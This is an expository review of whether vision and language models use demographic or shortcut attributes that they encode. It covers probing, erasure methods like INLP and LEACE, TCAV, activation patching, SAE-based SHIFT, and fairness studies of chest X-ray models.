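A comparison of deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is real, shows that encoding a person's group and being unfair can be only loosely related. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) divides people into six groups by sex and skin tone. The gap in the table is the largest difference between any two groups in either true or false positive rates. A probe that always guessed the largest group would be 17.0% accurate.

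| Detector | Gap between groups | Probe accuracy for group |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 17.6 points | 55.1% |
| DAG-FDD | 12.2 points | 37.7% |
| PG-FDD | 9.6 points | 22.1% |
| IIL | 1.5 points | 41.1% |

IIL, Ezeakunne and colleagues' own method, has by far the smallest gap, yet its activations reveal the group almost twice as often as PG-FDD's. The researchers explain that IIL's IRM penalty acts on the detector's output and doesn't stop the backbone from encoding the group. This doesn't prove that IIL ignores the group, because its training also penalises differences between the groups' average scores, and Lohaus and colleagues' networks met a similar requirement by using the group.

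Interventions on activations show more directly that a probe can overstate or understate what a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the patches containing the objects, but swapping in activations from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, such swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that, in the language model Qwen3 14B, directions that made a concept's parent category readable had only a weak effect on the predicted words.

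### Probes also pick up correlated features

A probe trained to predict sex may instead use another feature that differs between men and women. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the activations for sex would be enough for perfect accuracy. An example with four invented people illustrates why. The model has two activations, one representing a person's sex and the other their profession.

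| Person | Sex activation | Profession activation |
|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Man 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Man 2 | −3 | 1 |

The sex activation alone separates the women from the men, and the closest people are 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights the sex and profession activations equally also separates them, and everyone is 1.41 from the boundary. Common training methods favour the wider margin, so the probe uses profession even though this makes it no more accurate. Methods that erase the direction a probe has found can therefore erase some of the information about profession too.

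Correlated features can also keep a probe's accuracy high after the attribute has been removed. If profession matches sex for 80% of people, activations that contain only profession still let a probe predict sex with 80% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues point out that a probe can get the same score when information about sex remains, so the score doesn't show whether removal worked. They also criticise calling adversarial removal a failure just because a later classifier can recover the attribute, since a model can encode a feature without using it.

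A partial remedy is to train and test the probe only on people with the same true outcome. In the earlier example of 200 invented borrowers, the activations contained only the correct answer, repay or default, yet a probe could guess the group with 65% accuracy. Among those who repay, everyone has the same activations, so the probe can do no better than always naming the larger group. Deng and colleagues suggest such a test for their own networks. Mendelson and Belinkov split their data by label and found the same trends, so a correlation between overlap and the label probably doesn't explain their result.

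### One predictor or a backbone for others

How much it matters that activations encode the group depends on what the developer is claiming. A claim about one fixed predictor is about the decisions that backbone makes with that head. The Group DRO network's 86.3% worst-group accuracy is valid evidence for such a claim, even if the backbone fails with a different head. If a probe can predict sex from the activations, that is a reason to test whether the head uses sex, but it doesn't show that the head does.

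Encoding the group matters more when other people will reuse the backbone. They will train their own heads, often on data in which the group predicts the label, and a new head can use any group information in the activations. Orgad and colleagues warn that a language model debiased for one task may bring unexpected bias to another. A developer who shares a backbone should therefore freeze it, train new heads on the kind of biased data that users are likely to have, and compare the results with those from an ordinary backbone.

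That test's results hold only for the tasks and training procedures it covers. When Deng and colleagues reused their hair-colour backbones to recognise smiling, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for Group DRO but lowered it from 71.3% to 68.0% for JTT. The penalty also removed information that other users might need, lowering a probe's score for recognising black hair by up to 9.9 points. Users who retrain the whole network can lose the protection altogether. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training on the biased data, the Group DRO network's worst-group accuracy was 42.6% without the penalty and 44.4% with it.

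## How can one test whether a model uses what it encodes?

Testing whether a model uses an attribute requires an intervention. In an invented example, a loan model's backbone computes two activations for each applicant: t, which measures ability to repay, and g, which is +1 for group A and −1 for group B. The head multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Two applicants, one from each group, both have t = 2.

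| Head weights | Score in A, activations (2, 1) | Score in B, activations (2, −1) | Both scores after setting g to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

A probe can read the group perfectly from g with either head, because both heads share the same backbone. Erasing g changes nothing under the first head but changes both scores under the second, so only the second head uses the group.

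The test works here because t and g are separate activations. In a real network, researchers must estimate the direction that represents the group, and their estimate may overlap with the task direction. Suppose t is on average 1.5 higher in group A. The difference between the two groups' average activations is (1.5, 2), which points along v = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1).

Erasing each applicant's component along v turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) and (2, −1) into (1.76, −1.32). The first head, which ignores g, now scores the applicants 0.8 and 1.76. The erasure removed information about repayment and created a gap between two equally able people. Someone who saw the scores change might wrongly conclude that the model had been using group membership.

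### Changing the input

The most direct intervention is to edit the input and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut the copyright tag out of horse pictures. For fairness, a researcher can change a person's recorded group. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, average the size of the resulting change over n people:

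score = (1/n) Σ |P(Ŷ = 1 | x′) − P(Ŷ = 1 | x)|

Here x is a person's real record and x′ is the counterfactual record, which describes the same person as a member of the other group. A score of zero means the edit changed nobody's prediction.

The difficulty is deciding what else to change in x′. If only the recorded race changes, the test misses any reliance on features that depend on race, and the new record may describe an improbable person. Anderson and colleagues therefore also asked a language model to change whatever else race would plausibly affect, both for children with a possible urinary tract infection and for defendants in the COMPAS data.

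They discarded 32% of the rewritten records in the first dataset and 23% in the second because those records violated causal relationships they had estimated from the data. The estimates assume linear relationships and no hidden common causes. The score therefore depends on assumptions about what race influences, as well as on the model.

An input edit also doesn't locate the attribute inside the model, and some attributes, such as the colour cast of a hospital's images, are hard to edit without changing something else. Most other interventions change the model's activations instead.

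### Erasing an attribute with repeated probes

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove an attribute from a model's activations and measure how much worse the model does its job:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always naming the most common class.
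4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and measure its performance.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Any large edit can harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions. In the other, they gave the model the attribute's true value after the erasure and retrained the layer that makes the prediction. If performance recovers, losing the attribute is enough to explain the damage.

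The experiment used the final layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any edit. The table gives its accuracy after each edit, and the brackets show what a probe would score by always naming the most common class.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Property erased | Random directions erased | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
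| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Part of speech passes both controls, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. Phrase boundaries are easy to read from the activations, but erasing them did not hurt performance. Probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasure hurt performance, although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

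The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random was nearly as harmful. The finding on phrase boundaries is also limited, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4.

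### Erasing an attribute in one step

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that needs no repeated probes. It rests on a theorem about activations X and an attribute Z. No linear classifier can predict Z from X with a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, exactly when every group has the same average activations:

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every group z

The reason is that a linear score's average over a group equals the score of the group's average activations. If those averages match, every linear score has the same average in every group. Many edits would achieve this, and LEACE makes the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

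r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

The formula works from right to left:

1. Subtract the overall average, E[X].
2. Apply W, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
3. Apply P, which keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute.
4. Undo the rescaling with W⁺ and subtract the result from x.

Suppose the activations already vary equally in every direction, so W changes nothing, and two equally large groups have averages of (1, 2) and (1, −2). The overall average is then (1, 0), and P keeps only the second number. An applicant's activations of (3, 2.5) become (3, 2.5) − (0, 2.5) = (3, 0).

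Using a smaller edit to erase a property can change the conclusion about where a model uses it. To erase part of speech from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed only 17. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so INLP, the cruder method, probably pointed to the wrong part of the network.

*LEACE* also tests its method on professional biographies by erasing gender from BERT's final activations. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the head to the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. Even a provably complete linear erasure therefore doesn't guarantee that a new head will treat the groups equally.

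### When the attribute is associated with the task

Some of the trouble is unavoidable if the attribute is associated with the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no edit can then remove linear information about the attribute both from the data as a whole and among examples with the same label, unless it also destroys all linear information about the label. The conflict resembles the one between demographic parity and equalised odds.

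The main example is collapsed lungs and chest tubes. In a set of 19,237 X-rays, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A linear score that detects collapsed lungs therefore tends to be higher on average for images with a tube. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so any useful score has to offset the difference, for example by scoring patients with a tube lower.

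He and colleagues applied LEACE to the activations of a network pretrained on X-rays, then trained a new linear classifier to detect collapsed lungs. The table gives the classifier's AUROC. In the last two rows, the negative images show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Before erasure | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| With a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 |
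| Without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 |

The tube made a collapsed lung easier to detect before erasure but much harder to detect afterwards, just as the overlapping edit put the applicant from group A at a disadvantage.

LEACE also left behind some information about the tube. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure, as the theorem guarantees. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.77, down from 0.87 before erasure. A variant that erases the tube separately within each diagnosis left about as much information about it, but the AUROC for collapsed lungs fell only to 0.865.

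### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) estimates how the output would respond to a small change in the activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the procedure, using stripes and zebras as an example:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as pictures of striped objects, and a set of random pictures.
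2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.
3. For each zebra picture, compute the slope of the zebra output h along v, which is S = ∇h · v.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

A random set of pictures also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

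In the two-activation model, the gradient is the head's weights. With v = (0, 1), the slope for every applicant is 0 under the first head and 0.5 under the second. The second head's TCAV score is therefore 1. It would still be 1 if the weight on g were 0.001, because the score depends only on the sign of the slope. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the slope's size.

TCAV is also vulnerable to overlap. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the first head has a slope of 0.6 and a TCAV score of 1, although it ignores g. Repeating the procedure wouldn't expose this error if the concept examples also differed from the random ones in ability to repay in every run.

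### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's activations with the values they take for another input. It needs three runs:

1. Run the model on the original input and record the output.
2. Run it on a second input that differs in the attribute, and store the activations.
3. Run the original input again, but replace the chosen activation a with its stored value.

The effect is the change in some measure m of the output:

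effect = m(x, with a set to its stored value) − m(x)

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) illustrates this with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", where m compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. If patching one activation shifts m strongly towards "are", that activation affects the choice of verb. In the two-activation model, replacing g for the applicant in A with its value for the applicant in B lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.5 under the second head but does not change the score under the first.

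Patching thousands of activations one by one is slow. A common approximation estimates the effects of all the patches at once by multiplying the gradient for each activation by the difference between its stored and original values. Marks and colleagues found that this approximation underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over several points between the two values, as integrated gradients do.

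Anderson and colleagues use patching to divide the effect of race into indirect and direct effects. The indirect effect is the change in the model's output when the model processes the real record but one layer's activations come from the counterfactual record. The direct effect is the change when the model processes the counterfactual record but that layer's activations come from the real record.

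Their model was TabPFN, a 12-layer transformer for tabular data. Disabling the most important layer reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%. They still tried to reduce the effect at that layer by adding a vector to its activations. They calculated four vectors from the differences between real and counterfactual records, one for each combination of two datasets and two ways of constructing the counterfactuals, and tested each vector on both datasets.

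The average effect of race on the predicted probability fell by 0.018 to 0.154 in seven of the eight tests and rose by 0.165 in the eighth. The vector in the eighth test came from COMPAS records in which only race had changed, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these unrealistic records caused the increase. They report no comparison with a random vector of the same size, so some of the reductions may have come from making the model less responsive to its inputs in general.

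### SHIFT: switching off features

Erasure and TCAV require someone to name the attribute first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of features from a model's activations without labels. It writes each set of activations x as a sum:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ(x) is that feature's strength for input x, b is a constant and ε(x) is what the SAE fails to capture. Training makes most strengths zero for any input, which tends to make the features easier to interpret. A person can look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and judge what it represents.

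Marks and colleagues used SAEs in a method called SHIFT:

1. Find the features with the largest effect on the classifier's accuracy, using approximate patching.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features by setting their strengths to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data.

The researchers tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies. Their classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, including some that promote words associated with women.

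| Classifier | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

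The original classifier mostly followed gender. After SHIFT and retraining on the same biased biographies, it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data. Group DRO and reweighting could not have done this, because the training data contained no male nurses or female professors to give more weight to. Choosing features by human judgement also gave higher accuracy on the worst group than automatically choosing the 55 features with the most influence on gender predictions.

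However, the task may be too easy to show that SHIFT is worth the extra work. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies before training does about as well. A classifier trained this way on an early layer of the same language model reaches about 94% accuracy, and 89% on the worst group. On the later layer that SHIFT's classifier used, accuracy is about 87%.

Switching off only the ten features closest to the input words also gives most of SHIFT's improvement, with 86% accuracy and 72% on the worst group. SHIFT may therefore have worked here mainly by deleting gendered words, and it might fail wherever deleting words would fail.

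The best defense of SHIFT is that it can expose a shortcut nobody had identified, whereas someone has to suspect gender before deleting gendered words. That would be an advantage for an audit, but this experiment did not test it, because the researchers already knew that gender was the shortcut. Deleting gendered words does not always work either, since it barely reduced the bias of Orgad and colleagues' classifier, which covered many occupations.

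### Later attempts to switch off shortcuts

Switching off individual neurons works poorly when a single neuron carries both the shortcut and the intended feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied skin lesion photographs in which coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. They used heatmaps to find neurons that focused on the patch. Some did so consistently, while others focused on the patch in some images and the lesion in others.

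Disconnecting the neurons most focused on the patch raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. With a head retrained on balanced data, disconnecting them raised it from 51% to 56%. The gains may have been small because some neurons respond to both features, but heatmaps are also an unreliable way to choose which neurons to remove.

SAEs are meant to separate such mixtures, but they do not always allow better edits. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove gender from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They measured the KL divergence between the proportions of men and women in the CelebA images that CLIP retrieved and the proportions in the whole dataset. The divergence is zero when the two are identical.

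Without any edit, the divergence was 0.114. Switching off the gender features that a linear probe selected raised it to 0.260, although this varied a lot between runs. A better way of selecting features lowered it to 0.061, but the worst-group AUROC for hair colour fell from 0.755 to 0.528, close to random guessing. One possible reason is that this standard edit replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and so discards ε(x), which Marks and colleagues kept.

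Bărbălau and colleagues had more success when they used the SAE only to find a gender direction, then removed that direction from the original activations. This lowered the divergence to 0.035, with an AUROC of 0.629. An adjustment to protect the task brought the AUROC back to 0.752 but raised the divergence to 0.079.

SAEs trained on the same activations can find different features if they start from different random values, so a person who inspects only one SAE may miss part of a shortcut. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combines several SAEs, either by averaging their reconstructions or by training each one on what the earlier ones failed to capture. It reports that these combinations can remove shortcuts better than a single SAE.

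### What interventions assume

An intervention supports a claim about use only under certain assumptions, and researchers often don't state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They also found no such section in an audit of 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so it is weak evidence about the full papers. They propose that researchers list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false.

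One assumption of these tests is that the edited direction represents only the attribute. The chest-tube example violates it, because the directions for the tube and the diagnosis overlap. Elazar and colleagues' two controls can reveal some violations. SAE features raise the same problem. Lin and Liu cite a finding that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model, and that features in the larger one could be combinations of others. The size of the SAE may therefore affect what counts as "the gender feature".

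Researchers also assume that the model could produce the edited activations. Setting an activation to zero or patching a single direction can violate this assumption. Suppose a head takes two activations as input. The first is +1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the head gives it a weight of 0. The second is 0 for every real applicant, and the head gives it a weight of 1. Every real applicant therefore scores 0.

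A researcher chooses the direction (0.71, 0.71), which separates the groups perfectly. Patching the value along this direction from an applicant in B, (−1, 0), into one in A, (1, 0), gives (0, −1) and changes the score from 0 to −1. This wrongly suggests that the model uses the group, because the patch has only activated a pathway that no real applicant activates. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues that found misleading effects of this kind. An input edit would expose the error, since changing the applicant's group turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0) and leaves the score at 0.

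To conclude from a lack of effect that a model doesn't use an attribute, one must also assume that no other route carries the information. In Anderson and colleagues' model, disabling any one layer barely reduced the effect of race, yet the model clearly responded to race. Linear erasure can also leave information that nonlinear methods can recover. After He and colleagues erased attributes from CelebA activations with LEACE, linear classifiers could hardly predict them in new images, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A linear head can make little use of what remains, but later layers may be able to recover the attribute if the edit is made in an early layer.

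Erasing the attribute at every layer closes some of these routes. *LEACE* does this one layer at a time, fitting each erasure to activations changed by the earlier ones. Erasing part of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B this way raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so anyone using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

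## What have these checks found in medical imaging models?

Medical images contain many possible shortcuts, from printed markers to signs of a patient's age. Some are harder to judge than the background in Waterbirds, because an attribute such as age can also cause disease.

### Hospitals, markers and race

In an early study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University.

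A rule that ignores the lungs could have produced much of the higher score. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's. Across the full datasets, a rule that answers "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai X-ray and "no pneumonia" for every NIH X-ray would be right for 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 80% of those without it. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of those two rates, or about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set. Within a single hospital system, where the rule gives every X-ray the same answer and is therefore useless, their network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

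Another network identified the hospital system of more than 99.9% of the X-rays, so this information was easy to learn. To test whether it affected the diagnosis, Zech and colleagues changed how common pneumonia was at each system in the training data. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one system as at the other, results improved on new X-rays from those two systems but not on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise because those X-rays included only 39 pneumonia cases.

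Many early COVID-19 detectors had a worse version of this problem, because their positive and negative X-rays came from entirely different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted the patient's shoulders, the image edges and the laterality markers (letters showing the left or right side of the body).

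DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

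Testing at a new hospital doesn't expose shortcuts that also work there. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and COVID-19 patients were positioned differently from other patients in both of the study's datasets.

Race is harder to find in a heatmap than a marker is. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. Predictions from images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels were still better than chance, and one ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole.

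The result may not hold for every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well between institutions. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their results show that the images contain information about race, but not whether a diagnostic model uses it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained without demographic labels. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted sex, age and race better than three experienced radiologists did from the same 480 X-rays. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics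 in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) noted that it was still unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed a way to do it. Because age can be medically relevant, they count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their test trains a family of models that encode age to different degrees:

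1. Add a second head that predicts age to the diagnostic network, and train both heads together.
2. Multiply the age head's influence on the backbone by a chosen factor. Positive factors strengthen the encoding of age, and negative ones weaken it, as an adversary would.
3. Freeze each backbone and train a linear probe to predict age. A smaller average error means stronger encoding.
4. Measure how much the model's true and false positive rates change with age.
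5. Check whether the models that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

Combining 25 factors with five random starts gave 125 models for each dataset. The main task was detecting effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in NIH X-rays. Probes on ordinary models predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean and 6.4 for a network trained specifically to predict age.

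Brown and colleagues then changed the relationship between age and effusion by dropping some training examples. In the original data, patients with effusion were on average three years older than those without. They created a biased version that widened this difference to 11 years and a balanced version that roughly eliminated it. Stronger encoding of age correlated with greater unfairness in the original data (a rank correlation of 0.22) and more strongly in the biased data (0.67), but not in the balanced data.

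Comparing models across datasets gave very different results. Among models whose probes had an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differences, measured as changes in the odds of a positive prediction, averaged 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after biased training. The models encoded age about equally well, so the probe could not have shown which ones were unfair.

The test also found a race-based shortcut in models that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays. Some of the alternative models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

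The result for acne was less clear. A skin-disease model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but the correlation between encoding and unfairness was only 0.18 (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that the unfairness probably has another cause, such as acne looking different in older people. However, they took a correlation of 0.22 (p = 0.02) as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. The two correlations are close, and the fact that only one is statistically significant is weak evidence that the cases differ.

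Unlike erasing a direction in a finished model, shortcut testing retrains the whole network, so features other than age may change too. It shows whether a training set-up tends to produce an age shortcut, not how much one particular model relies on age.

### Fairness at new hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, with one model for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The training methods included ERM, Group DRO and two adversarial methods.

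They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often a model misses disease. When the task is to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, a miss means calling a sick patient healthy. In ordinary models, the gap between age groups could reach 30 percentage points.

Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The table compares these results with those of shortcut testing. A positive correlation means that models with stronger encoding tended to be less fair.

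| Study | Task | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 |
| Brown and colleagues | Effusion, biased data | Age | 0.67 |
| Brown and colleagues | Effusion, balanced data | Age | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Brown and colleagues | Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 |
| Brown and colleagues | Acne | Age | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Yang and colleagues | No abnormality | Age | 0.82 |
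| Yang and colleagues | No abnormality | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Yang and colleagues | Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Yang and colleagues | Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Yang and colleagues | Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

On new X-rays from the Boston hospital, Group DRO and adversarial training could close the gaps with little loss of AUROC. But among models trained to recognise normal X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. This trade-off is expected because equalised odds and calibration conflict.

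Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were consistently more accurate elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, and three had a positive correlation below 0.5. The correlations ranged from −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race to 0.98 for effusion and age.

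Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose among sufficiently accurate models using only the Boston data, over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose activations contained the least information about the attribute gave smaller average gaps on the external datasets than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. An adversarial training method gave the smallest average gaps on external datasets of all the training methods.

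The adversarial models' advantage may be small. Trafton's MIT News article, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes them as only slightly fairer on new patients than models trained with methods like Group DRO. The published p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, are also far too small to come from a comparison of 42 cases. They were apparently calculated by treating 1,000 random resamples of those cases as separate observations, which greatly overstates the certainty.

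There is less evidence for other kinds of image, since the tests at new sites used only chest X-rays. The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the gaps between patient groups within each dataset. For skin photographs, they were below two percentage points. For detecting retinal disease, the gap was 43 points between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40, but only three points between men and women.

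### How far do the two studies conflict?

The two conclusions mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data for the same task. When Brown and colleagues did that, they also found that stronger encoding usually went with greater unfairness. Their warning about encoding comes from comparing models trained on different data, where the same amount of encoding went with very different amounts of unfairness.

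A hospital that probes a single purchased model therefore can't tell from the result whether the model is fair. But a developer with many versions trained on the same data can reasonably prefer one that encodes the attribute less, if it is accurate enough. This fits Parikh and colleagues' advice to reduce group information rather than remove all of it.

The studies disagree about how strong the relationship is. All five correlations that Yang and colleagues highlight are above 0.5, but only one of the five from shortcut testing is. Part of the reason may be that disease and demographics are more strongly associated in the Boston data than in the NIH data. That would fit with the shortcut testing result that the biased effusion data gave a higher correlation than the original data.

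The published p-values imply that each of the five correlations rests on about 24 to 34 models, not thousands. These models differed in settings such as the learning rate, which could affect both encoding and fairness without one causing the other. Brown and colleagues deliberately changed the encoding of age, so their results are better evidence of cause and effect. But they didn't test whether fairness carries over to new hospitals, so their results aren't evidence against the advice to prefer models that encode less.

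### Removing attributes from foundation models

Hospitals increasingly start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that others adapt by training a small head. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on 230,697 X-rays from the same Boston hospital, using their embeddings, the activations of each model's final layer.

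To measure how much the diagnostic head used an attribute, they subtracted the part of each embedding that the attribute linearly predicts, retrained the head and recorded how far its AUROC fell. They did this for 24 attributes and ten X-ray findings. The table gives averages for three of the attributes.

| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
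| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but had almost no effect on diagnostic AUROC. Heart failure had the largest effect, although it was harder to read. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding explained about half of the variation in how far AUROC fell. Kim and colleagues suggest that hospitals use such associations in their own data to decide which attributes to audit first.

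They also found that removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered AUROC by 0.026 but did not narrow the differences in AUROC between men and women or between age groups, which casts doubt on removal as a remedy for unfairness. By contrast, Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from CheXpert embeddings and found that age gaps in underdiagnosis (calling a patient with disease healthy) became smaller.

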